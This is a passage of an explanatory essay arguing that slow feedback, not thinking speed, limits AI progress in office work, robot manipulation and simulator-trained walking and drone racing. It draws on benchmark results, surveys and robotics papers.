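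When several firms trade on the same pattern, their orders move the price and the profit shrinks. Suppose a strategy starts with an *S* of 1, and its advantage halves every year. The evidence for it is strongest after about 22 months, when its average return is 0.77 standard errors above zero, and weakens from then on. For the evidence ever to reach two standard errors, the strategy would have to start with an *S* of about 2.6. If fast agents found and copied patterns sooner, there would be even less time to test whether a strategy works, although every order would still be digital and take microseconds.

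## Office work on a computer: instant edits, human judges

Traders get their verdicts from prices, while most office workers get theirs from a client or a manager.

Suppose a consultant is writing a 2,000-word report for a client who wants to know whether to open a second shop. At 750 tokens a second, a model would write the text in under four seconds. It could check some things itself, such as whether the costs add up and the links open. But only the client can decide whether the report is useful, and the client replies the next day, maybe with only a vague request to make it more decisive.

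If a person needs four hours for each draft and the client always replies after 24 hours, three drafts take 84 hours. Instant drafting cuts that to 72 hours, a speedup of 1.17 times. The maximum speedups worked out earlier were 21 times for a software change and 1.02 times for a wet-lab experiment, so the report is much closer to the wet-lab experiment. The client's approval is also only an early guess at whether the second shop will make money, which nobody will know for a year or more.

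### Chores with a right answer

A program can check plenty of office work without relying on anyone's taste. If the job is to copy the totals from ten invoices into a spreadsheet, the program can open the finished file and compare the numbers. OSWorld, a test of 369 jobs on ordinary desktop computers, grades each job pass or fail this way. The median job takes a person about two minutes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the best score rose from about 12% to 66.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 has since reached 83.5% on a revised version of the test.

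Longer jobs are much harder for agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, June 2026) describes 108 new tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must follow a tutorial, work out the right amount from messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, and find missing employee details in an old report. A new email changes the task halfway through, and the agent can settle one inconsistency only by asking the user. The best agent at publication, Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks.

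OpenAI later reported a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, but the two numbers measure different things. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes the test's two scoring methods. Binary accuracy counts only perfect results, while partial accuracy averages the credit earned for each piece of a task. OpenAI's figure is partial accuracy, and by that measure Opus 4.8 scored 54.8%. The two methods can give very different scores. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, so an agent that passed each one 95% of the time, independently, would earn 95% in partial credit but complete only a quarter of the tasks. Binary accuracy is the more relevant measure for an accounts department that rejects any claim with a wrong figure in it.

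Agents had gone much further in software by then. Even the older Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of more than five hours on METR's software tasks. Both tests are digital and scored automatically. XLANG Lab chose hard tasks, which explains some of the difference, but the failures it describes suggest another cause. The agents clicked and coded competently, but they lost track of requirements, missed messages that arrived while they worked, guessed when they should have asked, and spent under 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. A compiler reports an error immediately, whereas an expense portal will accept a claim from an agent that has overlooked an email, and the agent gets no sign of the mistake until somebody rejects the claim.

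### Two tests with human judges

For work without a right answer, researchers have to ask people. The two best-known attempts reach very different scores.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment. Experts in the same occupation see the request and rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. A comparison takes more than an hour on average.

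*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients. Three judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Research, writing, spreadsheets | Design, video, audio, 3D models |
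| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What counts as success | Judges rate it as good as the expert's work, or better | Judges rate it as good as the freelancer's work, or better |
| Best score at launch (October 2025) | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Latest best score | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

The bar for success is nearly the same in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, so it cannot account for much of the gap between them. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point to the Index's longer projects and to the weakness of current models at anything involving images and sound. Length is the less convincing explanation, because in Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents did no worse on freelance projects that had taken people longer. They failed at some quick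 jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones in minutes. The kind of work seems to matter more. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists report writing and data retrieval among the few areas of early success, and these are close to what GDPval tests.

Better testing conditions explain part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%. According to Brand and Burnham, agents at launch had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, a budget of $150 per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise its drafts.

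In both tests, the agent gets a complete brief and delivers once, with no exchange between worker and client. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, so that the model had to work out the context for itself, GPT-5 did worse. Mazeika and colleagues also left out work that takes time to evaluate, such as search engine optimisation, which means editing a website so that it ranks higher in search results. The edits take seconds, but the ranking may take months to change. Both scores therefore describe a single attempt at the office work that is easiest to judge.

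### The cost of reading

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a model saves an expert. An expert needs 404 minutes on average to do one of the tasks and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. In their simplest scheme, the expert reviews one attempt by the model and does the whole task themselves if the attempt is not good enough.

| Model | Speed compared with an expert, before review | Win rate | Speed compared with an expert, after review and redoing |
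|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 327× | 12.5% | 0.87× |
| o4-mini | 186× | 29.1% | 1.02× |
| o3 | 161× | 35.2% | 1.08× |
| GPT-5 | 90× | 39.0% | 1.12× |

GPT-4o, the fastest model, saved the least time. Experts would have finished sooner without it, because its attempts were usually not good enough and the time spent reading them was wasted. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes per task, but instant attempts would have raised its overall gain only from 1.12 to 1.14. If every attempt had been good enough, the gain would have been 3.6, and making the attempts instant would have added almost nothing to that.

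The true gains are probably larger. An expert can often repair a weak draft instead of starting again, and the most common rating for GPT-5's losing attempts was "acceptable but subpar". The calculation also ignores the time needed to review human work. On the other hand, the 109 minutes cover only the reading, not the hours a document may first spend in somebody's inbox.

Newer models finish the tasks in fewer turns. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, counted 24 turns per GDPval task for GPT-6 Astra and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fewer turns shorten the editing part of the loop, which was already short.

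### Stand-ins for the client

Developers who want quick verdicts on office work have to replace the client's judgment with a check that takes seconds. One method is a *rubric*, a list of specific requirements that the finished work should meet. APEX-Agents, a test built from tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law, has a language model check each answer against a rubric. This suits questions such as whether a data breach involved personal information, because experts can list the facts a good answer must contain. Rubrics are a poor fit for design, where Mazeika and colleagues found that work could meet every requirement and still look unprofessional.

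Another method is to have a model judge the work as a whole. OpenAI trained one to imitate GDPval's experts, and it agreed with them 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between the experts themselves. The Center for AI Safety had less success with its own model judge. The researchers tuned it on older agents until it accepted about 3% of their projects, as people had, then tried it on two newer agents. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people accepted 8.33%.

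The judge still ranked the agents in nearly the right order, so it is useful for tracking progress, but using it to supply training rewards would be much riskier. Even if it passed every project that people accepted, about 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects it passed would be ones people had rejected, and training would reinforce whatever led the judge to pass them. For example, one client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive image from an image generator, but the 3D model that the image was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge can detect this only by opening the 3D file in the right program, and current agents are weak at operating such programs, whether they are doing the work or judging it.

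Developers also build copies of the software. XLANG Lab runs its own versions of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat, so that every attempt starts from the same accounts and messages. One program plays the user and answers the agent's questions from a fixed set of facts, and other programs check the final state of the files and accounts. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a similar test, Agents' Last Exam, with more than 1,000 tasks in resettable copies of real software. Both exist to test agents, but a simulated office also meets Karpathy's conditions for training if developers can reset it, run many copies and score the work automatically.

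Building such a benchmark takes people a long time. XLANG Lab's trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks, because tasks proposed by a model tended to have unrealistic documents and loopholes in the scoring. Even careful scoring can fail to check everything the user asked for. If a user wants the shortest walking route and the check covers only the stops along the way, a driving route passes. The simulated user is also far easier to deal with than a real one, since it answers at once and never changes its request. *LongHorizon-Harness* used the same model as worker, simulated user and judge, so the simulated user and judge could share the worker's misunderstanding and fail to catch it. In OSWorld 2.0 this affects a small part of the score, as model judges decide only about 12% of it.

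Agents can also inspect their own work. Prompting GPT-5 to turn its documents into images and look at them raised its win rate on GDPval by about five percentage points and removed the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs. Such checks are quick and reliable, but they catch only faults that can be found without a client.

### Results in firms

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Among respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their company was scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among all respondents, 37% credited AI with any effect on their company's operating earnings, about the same as the year before. The earnings figure covers companies of all sizes, so it does not show that the large companies gained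 nothing from their agents.

Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. Waiting could explain why those gains don't show up in company accounts. If an analyst finishes a report on Tuesday instead of Thursday, but the committee that must approve it meets on Friday, the company gains nothing unless the analyst has something else worth doing in the meantime. Programmers have the same problem when they wait for code review. But the survey did not measure waiting, and other explanations fit equally well. People may overrate their own productivity, AI costs money (about a fifth of respondents said the expense had limited their use), and many other things affect a large company's earnings.

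Executives in another survey were gloomier. Diario TI's *Impacto financiero de la IA* (2026) cites a working paper based on answers from almost 6,000 of them in four countries. AI was in use at 69% of their firms, and 89% saw no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years. Most of that period came before agents could do much office work, so the 89% figure is weak evidence about current agents.

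### Software or physical work?

Office tasks with a right answer are like software work, at least once somebody has built a simulated copy of the office and written checks for the answers. When a client has to judge the work, most of each cycle is spent waiting, much as in physical work, so faster drafting barely shortens it.

While an agent waits for a reply, it can work for other clients, but someone has to read each draft. At GDPval's rates, one copy of GPT-5 working without a break would produce enough work to keep about 24 reviewers busy. Unlike a cell culture, a reader can sometimes hurry. An anxious client may answer in ten minutes, and a manager can decide that some reports no longer need approval.

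When the reader won't respond any faster, a fast agent does better to think longer before it sends anything. In the consultant's case, instant drafting saved 12 hours over three rounds. A draft good enough to eliminate one of those rounds would save another 24 hours.

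## Robot hands: why handling objects lags behind coding

Robots have been much slower to learn to handle objects, which roboticists call *manipulation*, than agents have been to learn to program. Quick, clear feedback can't fully explain the gap, because somebody folding a towel can see at once whether the corners meet. A consultant, by comparison, may wait a day for a client's reply. The best-known account of why manipulation is so hard for machines is nearly forty years old.

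### Moravec's paradox

In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. He argued that the parts of the brain used for seeing and moving have evolved over a billion years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. In his view, abstract thought seems harder than it is because people have not yet mastered it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes the original passages in his essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*.

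Erdil (2024) argues in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, written while at the AI-tracking organisation Epoch AI, that a skill resists automation when it is evolutionarily old and natural selection also strongly rewarded improvements in it. Grasping meets both conditions. Erdil points out that age alone cannot explain the difficulty, since communication is ancient too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do.

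He also argues that evolution could not have passed on detailed knowledge of how to hold a cup, because the genome is too small. Its roughly three billion base pairs can store at most 750 megabytes (he gives 400), while the brain's 100 trillion connections would need roughly 100 terabytes at one byte each. People must instead inherit a body and a brain that learn such skills from little practice. An AI system with poorer learning methods can still catch up if it trains on far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, as language models did with text.

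On this basis, Erdil expected machines to automate software engineering and the abstract parts of research early, and car repair, plumbing and surgery late. He calls this picture speculative. The prediction has held up for software, but programming also has plentiful examples and quick automatic checks, so its early automation is weak evidence for the evolutionary explanation.

Narayanan doubts that the pattern exists. Testing the paradox would require taking a fair sample of tasks, rating how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plotting one rating against the other. Nobody has done this. Many tasks are easy for both, such as playing noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or share prices. Researchers mostly ignore these and discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. A plot of only those tasks would show the paradox whether or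 not it held in general.

Narayanan also thinks the evolutionary story treats reasoning as a separate skill when it may depend on the older ones. Computers reason well in closed domains with fixed rules, like chess, and much worse in law, perhaps because there is no way to quickly check whether millions of legal arguments are right. This is close to Wei's and Karpathy's explanation of which jobs AI learns well. Narayanan recalls that researchers used to cite computer vision as an example of the paradox. They stopped after object recognition improved abruptly around 2012, when researchers began training neural networks on graphics processors, using ideas that mostly dated from the 1980s. He considers it false comfort to assume that robots cannot make a similar jump.

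### From warehouses to kitchens

Even if the paradox is not a general law, robots in 2026 were much worse at handling objects than agents were at writing code. In February, Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviewed the evidence on eleven handling tasks. Amazon built one of the robots in the table, and Figure and Physical Intelligence are robotics companies.

| Stage | Tasks | Example |
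|---|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking varied items in a warehouse | Amazon's Vulcan works at close to human speed |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting parcels, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom | Figure's robot sorted parcels for an hour with a claimed 95% accuracy, about four times slower than a worker |
| Severe limits even in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a computer, inserting small objects, cleaning a kitchen, watering plants, taking out the rubbish | Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key in a lock, about five times slower than a person |
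| Only fragments shown | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals | A Berkeley robot positioned planks while a person drove the screws |

Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots of this kind succeed more than 99% of the time. A warehouse owner can arrange the building around the robot. Vulcan barely moves from its spot, works in an area closed to people, and calls for help with items it cannot handle. Commercial laundry falls between the warehouse and the home. Robots from DYNA Robotics folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial laundry customers in three months, and 99% passed inspection, but towels vary much less than a family's laundry.

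Rivière and Denain conclude that the main obstacle is poor *transfer*, the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining. Most demonstrations show a robot trained for one task in one setting. Robots are also typically three to ten times slower than people, but Rivière and Denain think this matters less because a robot can work 20 hours a day. Those hours would make up for a robot being 2.5 times slower than a person working an eight-hour shift. At typical speeds, a robot would do only two to seven hours' worth of human work a day, so slowness still costs a factory money, though it matters little to someone who leaves a robot folding laundry while they are out.

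In September 2025 Benjie Holson, a roboticist outside Physical Intelligence, published 15 challenges for robots, including spreading peanut butter and turning a sock inside out. He expected the hardest to take a year or more. Physical Intelligence's robots completed 11 of them within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, but they were still unreliable. In the company's own report, *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), they succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and got 72% of the way through the tasks. Holson warned that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make them fail.

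### Chores in a simulator

The widely repeated claim that robots succeed in only 12% of "real household tasks" is misleading, because the figure comes from a simulation. Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2026 makes the claim, compares the figure with 89.4% on a simulated test called RLBench, and attributes the difference to the gap between predictable laboratories and unpredictable homes. The press repeated it, as in Ticong (2026), *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*. The exact figure, 12.4%, comes from the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which a later section of the same Index describes as a simulation. The challenge uses tasks from *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024), which surveyed people about everyday activities and then built a simulator called OmniGibson to run them.

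Both percentages are therefore simulator scores, and the tests differ mainly in how long and complicated the tasks are. RLBench's 18 tasks are short, such as stacking items. The 2025 challenge's 50 tasks averaged 6.6 minutes and required a robot to move through cluttered rooms and coordinate two arms, according to the winners' paper, *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025). Small error rates add up over a long task. A robot that got each step right 89.4% of the time would finish a 19-step task only 12% of the time.

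A year later the winning team completed 48.2% of its attempts, as He, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*. The 2026 challenge had twice as many tasks and a tighter time limit, so this score is not directly comparable with the 2025 one. He and colleagues came second with 41.2%. In their own tests, their system completed 38.1% of attempts at the 50 older tasks and 43.8% at the new ones. The best comparable result they list for 2025 is 14.4%, so the success rate on the older tasks was about 2.6 times as high a year later, even though robots had less time to finish.

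General-purpose language models have also begun to control robots directly. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), GPT-6 Astra chose the movements of robot arms in the RoboDojo test and succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 trials. This low score still beat all 40 publicly available controllers trained specifically for robots. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) gave Astra 14 BEHAVIOR tasks. It earned 0.639 of the available credit, compared with 0.108 for their own controller. They had picked those tasks because Astra did better on them in trials, so the comparison favors Astra.

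In other tests, the difficulty was in the movements themselves. *VICTR* (2026) reports that Astra always identified the right objects and their roles, but put a square on a peg in only 20% of attempts and never completed a sorting task. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models did far better when they supervised a trained robot controller than when they moved the arm themselves. Even then, the pair usually did worse than the controller alone, except on tasks the controller could not do.

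In November 2026, Artificial Analysis gave nine models control of a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that all nine earned full marks for crossing a warehouse without disturbing the packages, but none put any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, it squeezed the box between the robot's palms instead of gripping it.

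Results on real robots are hard to compare because each team chooses its own tasks. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, reports 57.92% success on 12 tabletop tasks with 20 attempts at each, compared with 26.67% for π0.5, a widely used model from Physical Intelligence. Figure says its newest system completed 56% of trials in 30 homes that its robots had never seen, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole job.

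### How long one attempt takes

A program can restore a coding agent's sandbox in moments, but after a robot spreads peanut butter, somebody has to wash the knife and fetch more bread. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* lists such resets among the burdens that tests of language models do not have. Robots also break things. When Artificial Analysis added a breakable dish to its simulation and told the models it was fragile, seven of them broke it at least once. A simulator can restore the dish, but in a real kitchen somebody has to clean up and replace it.

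Suppose an attempt takes four minutes, about as long as the Shanghai team's robot takes to make a filter coffee, and resetting takes another minute. A robot running 17 hours a day could then make about 200 attempts, so it would take about 160,000 robots to match the 33 million daily attempts that 100,000 coding sandboxes could make.

Simulated attempts leave nothing to clean up, but household scenes are slow to simulate. The Shanghai team estimated that running 1,000 BEHAVIOR attempts one after another would take 1,275 hours, or 76 minutes each, for chores that take a person about six minutes. Running many attempts in parallel on eight graphics processors cut the total to 18.1 hours. Larchenko and colleagues ran six simulators on one processor, with a combined speed faster than real time.

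When a language model controls a robot, computing the next movement often takes longer than making it. The robotics company Galbot reports in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) that 30 seconds of simulated walking required 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, nearly three hours in all. The simulation paused during each call, but a real robot would have fallen over. He et al. describe another system in which Astra completed 37% of the BEHAVIOR tasks, taking more than 400 minutes per task including preparation.

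A faster model would help such robots a great deal, until the speed of the arm became the limit. Better software can provide some of the same speedup. Laurente-Ticong describes a test in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. New control tools let the model adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once instead of waiting for its next response. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and successes rose from five in ten to ten in ten, with the same model and no increase in the number of calls to it. OpenAI's engineers similarly made coding agents faster by rewriting the software around the model.

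### The 100,000-year data gap

Most robots learn from *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and movements. Eight hours of this work yield eight hours of data. In The Robot Report's interview *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg compares this with the text available to language models, estimating that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text on the internet. At 240 words a minute without a break, that is roughly 12.6 trillion words.

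Robot data is tiny by comparison. The 20,000 demonstrations for the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge total about 1,950 hours, or 81 days. According to the AI Index, the Chinese company AgiBot has a fleet of about 100 humanoid robots that people steer for up to 17 hours a day. At that rate, the fleet would need about 1,400 years to record 100,000 years of data. AgiBot has built around 10,000 robots, which would need about 14 years if they all worked those hours.

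The calculation does not show how much data a useful robot needs. Goldberg believes robots need more data than language models did, because handling objects is more complex than language. But a laundry robot does not need data about plumbing, and Holson notes that developers now begin with a model that has already learned from text and pictures what a teapot is. Starting from such a model, Physical Intelligence needed less than nine hours of recordings for most of Holson's challenges.

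Developers cannot simply download the missing data. Lambert (2023) observed in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?* that they usually have to build robot datasets themselves, and expected progress to depend on robots that people already use. Goldberg likewise recommends engineering a robot that is good enough to sell and letting it record data as it works, as Ambi Robotics does with machines that sort packages.

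Another approach is to record people. Figure planned to spend a billion dollars over a year paying people to film themselves doing chores (Koetsier, 2026, *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*). If all of it went on pay at $20 an hour, it would buy 50 million hours of video, or about 5,700 years. Figure's own comparison suggests that human recordings can help, although Goldberg had doubted that video would help much because a flat picture does not record the exact movements of a hand. Given the same training in the three chores, a model first trained on Figure's human dataset completed 56% of trials in unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a model without that stage.

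Developers can also reuse data from one robot on another. Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.7 model folded clothes with two industrial arms after learning the task only on smaller, cheaper ones, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). If that works widely, each hour of recording will be more useful.

### Evolution, data, practice or hardware

Hardware causes some failures. Physical Intelligence's gripper is too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and the robot could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which broke the rules. Galbot found that Astra struggled to coordinate finger contacts when it controlled a robot hand directly, though the model may be as much at fault as the hand. Holson says touch sensors are expensive, delicate and far behind cameras. He had assumed that using a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but Physical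 Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone. Cameras near the fingers show how far the rubber fingertips and the knife bend, and the model infers the force from that.

Teleoperation is a simple way to test whether hardware is the problem. If a person can do a chore by steering the robot's arms, the arms are good enough and the trained controller is the problem. Physical Intelligence could record such demonstrations for most of the challenges, so poor hands alone don't explain why its robots then failed in about half of their attempts.

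Evolution explains well why people are so skilled with their hands, but it is a poor guide to when machines will match them. For vision, an evolutionary argument would have led to the same forecast in 2011 as in 1988. Evolution also doesn't predict which handling tasks machines will master first. Taking a bag of sweets from a warehouse shelf uses the same ancient skill as taking one from a kitchen cupboard, but robots do only the first commercially.

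The evidence that scarce data causes the lag is more direct. Figure says it held the other training conditions constant when it removed its human dataset. Physical Intelligence trained a standard image-and-language model for Holson's challenges, without the broad robot training behind its own model. That version completed none of the challenges and got 9% of the way through on average, compared with 72% for the company's own model. The company concludes that Moravec's paradox is about the scarcity of data. Both companies' businesses depend on large datasets, and no independent group appears to have repeated either comparison.

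Robots can also improve without more demonstrations. BEHAVIOR contestants had 200 demonstrations per task in both years. One team, He and colleagues, began with a model already trained on large amounts of video. Larchenko and colleagues mostly trained their 2025 winner for longer, and their credit on the older tasks rose from 0.260 to 0.371.

Data is scarce partly because practice is slow. A robot that could try things quickly and safely would produce its own data. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) gave AI agents 128 practice episodes on each of six hard BEHAVIOR chores, in simulators running side by side, and another model reviewed each run of their code. The agents earned 46.5% of the available credit. A year earlier, the team that would win the 2026 challenge had earned 3.3% on the same chores. Coding agents practise in a similar way, and the result shows that many quick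 attempts can help with handling too. But the agents both practised and took the test in a simulator. Goldberg says that simulation works fairly well for running and acrobatics but has done little for useful work with the hands.

Rivière and Denain consider poor transfer the most important obstacle, and it could result from scarce data and slow practice together. Holson estimates that each step towards handling new objects and places takes about ten times as much data. Nine hours of recordings for one sock on one table would become 90 hours for the next step and 900 for the one after. AgiBot's fleet could record 900 hours in about half a day, but if all the robots were in one building, they would learn only about that building. Physical Intelligence trained the model that tidied unfamiliar bedrooms on data from around 104 homes. Speeding up a controller a hundredfold would not give it access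 to more homes, but each person Figure pays to film chores can add a different kitchen to the data.

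## Walking, flying and driving: physical skills practised in simulators

When a robot practises with its hands, each attempt takes time because the arm has to move and somebody has to tidy up afterwards. Much of the practice for walking and flying, and some of it for driving, can instead take place in a simulator, where thousands of robots can practise at once and restart immediately after failing. If slow trials are what limits robots' manual skills, robots should have learned to walk, fly and drive much sooner than to fold laundry.

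### How a simulated robot learns to walk

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, on a single workstation. The controller is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, and all 4,096 simulated copies of the robot used the same one.

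Fifty times a second, the controller receives measurements from each robot, including the body's speed and tilt, the angles of the joints and the height of the ground at 108 nearby points. It then sets a target angle for each joint. The simulator calculates how the motors, legs and ground push on one another and where the body ends up. A formula adds points for moving at the commanded speed and direction, and deducts points for jerky movements and knocking a knee or shin against something. A robot that lands on its body starts again.

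After 24 commands, or about half a second of walking, the training procedure pools the records of all the robots. Where a command led to a better score than expected, the procedure adjusts the controller to make similar commands more likely in similar situations. The robots then continue with the adjusted controller, and the cycle repeats 1,500 times. During training, a robot that crosses its eight-metre square moves on to steeper slopes or higher steps, and one that covers less than half the distance it should have goes back to easier ground.

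If 4,096 simulated robots move at real-time speed, they gather about 68 hours of practice every minute. The training came fairly close to that rate. Its 1,500 cycles gave each robot 12 minutes of walking, for a total of 819 hours, or 34 days. The computer finished in under 20 minutes, a rate of at least 41 hours of practice a minute. On flat ground, training took less than four minutes. Earlier controllers for rough ground had taken between 12 and 120 hours to train.

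Training time fell almost in proportion to the number of robots up to about 4,000, and more slowly after that. The adjustments have to happen one after another, and if each robot contributes much less than half a second of movement to a cycle, the procedure has too little to learn from.

Shorter training runs also let the researchers test successive changes faster. Early controllers often dragged a leg or held the body too high or too low, so the researchers changed the scoring formula and trained again. They could try 24 formulas in an eight-hour day at 20 minutes a run, compared with four months at 120 hours a run. If a researcher thinks for 20 minutes between runs, an agent that thought instantly could double the pace of this work when a run takes 20 minutes, but would speed it up by only 0.3% when a run takes 120 hours. With a faster simulator, walking research therefore gains much more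 from fast thinking, as programming does.

### From the simulator to a real robot

A controller that walks perfectly in a simulator may fall over on a real floor, because no simulator matches reality exactly. The real floor may be more slippery, the battery heavier, or the motors a few milliseconds slower to respond. Developers often deal with this through *domain randomisation*, in which they randomly vary the simulated robots' friction, mass and delay within a plausible range. A controller that scores well across the whole range does not depend on any one value, so it is more likely to work on the real robot.

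Rudin and colleagues varied the friction of the ground by a factor of 2.5, added errors to the sensor readings and shoved the simulated robots every ten seconds. ANYmal's motors contain springs that are hard to describe in equations, so a small neural network modelled the motors instead. The real robot then walked up and down stairs with the controller unchanged. However, its laser-scanned map of the ground was worse than the simulated one, and the researchers had to limit its speed to 0.6 metres a second. They do not report a success rate for these trials.

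Robots can also learn to walk without a simulator. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* that long trial and error can damage a legged robot. They therefore designed a training method that needs fewer attempts and used it to teach a small real robot to walk. *A Walk in the Park* (2022) cut the training time to 20 minutes.

### Humanoids in 2026

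Balancing on two legs is harder than on four, and in 2015 humanoid robots fell over constantly while four-legged ones were already trotting up stairs. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) attributes much of the improvement since then to reinforcement learning in simulators, which replaced separate hand-written programs for each movement with a single network that coordinates the whole body.

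The fastest humanoid robots now run faster than people. Lightning, built by the phone maker Honor, won a robot half-marathon in Beijing in April 2026 in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, compared with a men's record of about 57 minutes. The best robot a year earlier took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, according to Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026). In August, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's 9.58, according to *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

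These times are better evidence of speed than of reliability. Only about 40% of the robots in the half-marathon ran without remote control. BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026) reports that teams could pick up robots that fell, and that Lightning needed help after a collision near the finish. The race results also don't show how much of the improvement came from simulators. An engineer on the winning team said that industry could use what the team had learned about structural reliability and cooling, which suggests that better hardware contributed.

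Sangbae Kim, who designs robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes a stronger case for hardware in the Quanta Magazine article. Reinforcement learning is old, he says, but robots with conventional motors broke whenever the controller made a mistake. Springier electric motors, which became cheaper over the past decade, let robots survive these mistakes.

Walking robots still have trouble in ordinary buildings. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics answered "Not reliably" when asked whether Digit, his company's humanoid, could handle any staircase or doorway.

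### Racing drones against champions

Drone racing shows that a controller may need little real practice after training in a simulator. In the 2019 AlphaPilot contest, the two best autonomous drones took almost twice as long as a professional pilot to complete the course. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) reported that their drone, Swift, had won several races against each of three human champions.

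A professional pilot designed the course, a 75-metre lap with seven square gates, and each champion had a week to practise on it. The drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion, and the first to complete three laps won. Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, a total of 15 out of 25. If Swift and the champions had been equally good, it would have won at least that many by chance about one time in five. So Swift was at the champions' level, but there is only weak evidence that it was better, although it did set the fastest time by half a second.

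Swift's controller trained for 50 minutes on 100 simulated drones in parallel. The researchers then flew the real drone around the course for about 50 seconds and recorded how its movements and position estimates differed from the simulator's predictions. They added those differences to the simulator and trained the controller a little more. Repeating the procedure brought almost no further improvement.

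This approach uses measurements instead of random variation. In a more realistic simulation, a controller trained with random variation could not complete a single lap, while Swift's could. Swift had an advantage in this comparison, because only its controller had trained on the real flight data. The other controllers did better when they also received data on the errors in position, but only Swift's completed the course reliably. However, 50 seconds of data from one course describe only that course. Swift could fail if the lighting changed, and unlike the human pilots, it had never learned to recover from a crash.

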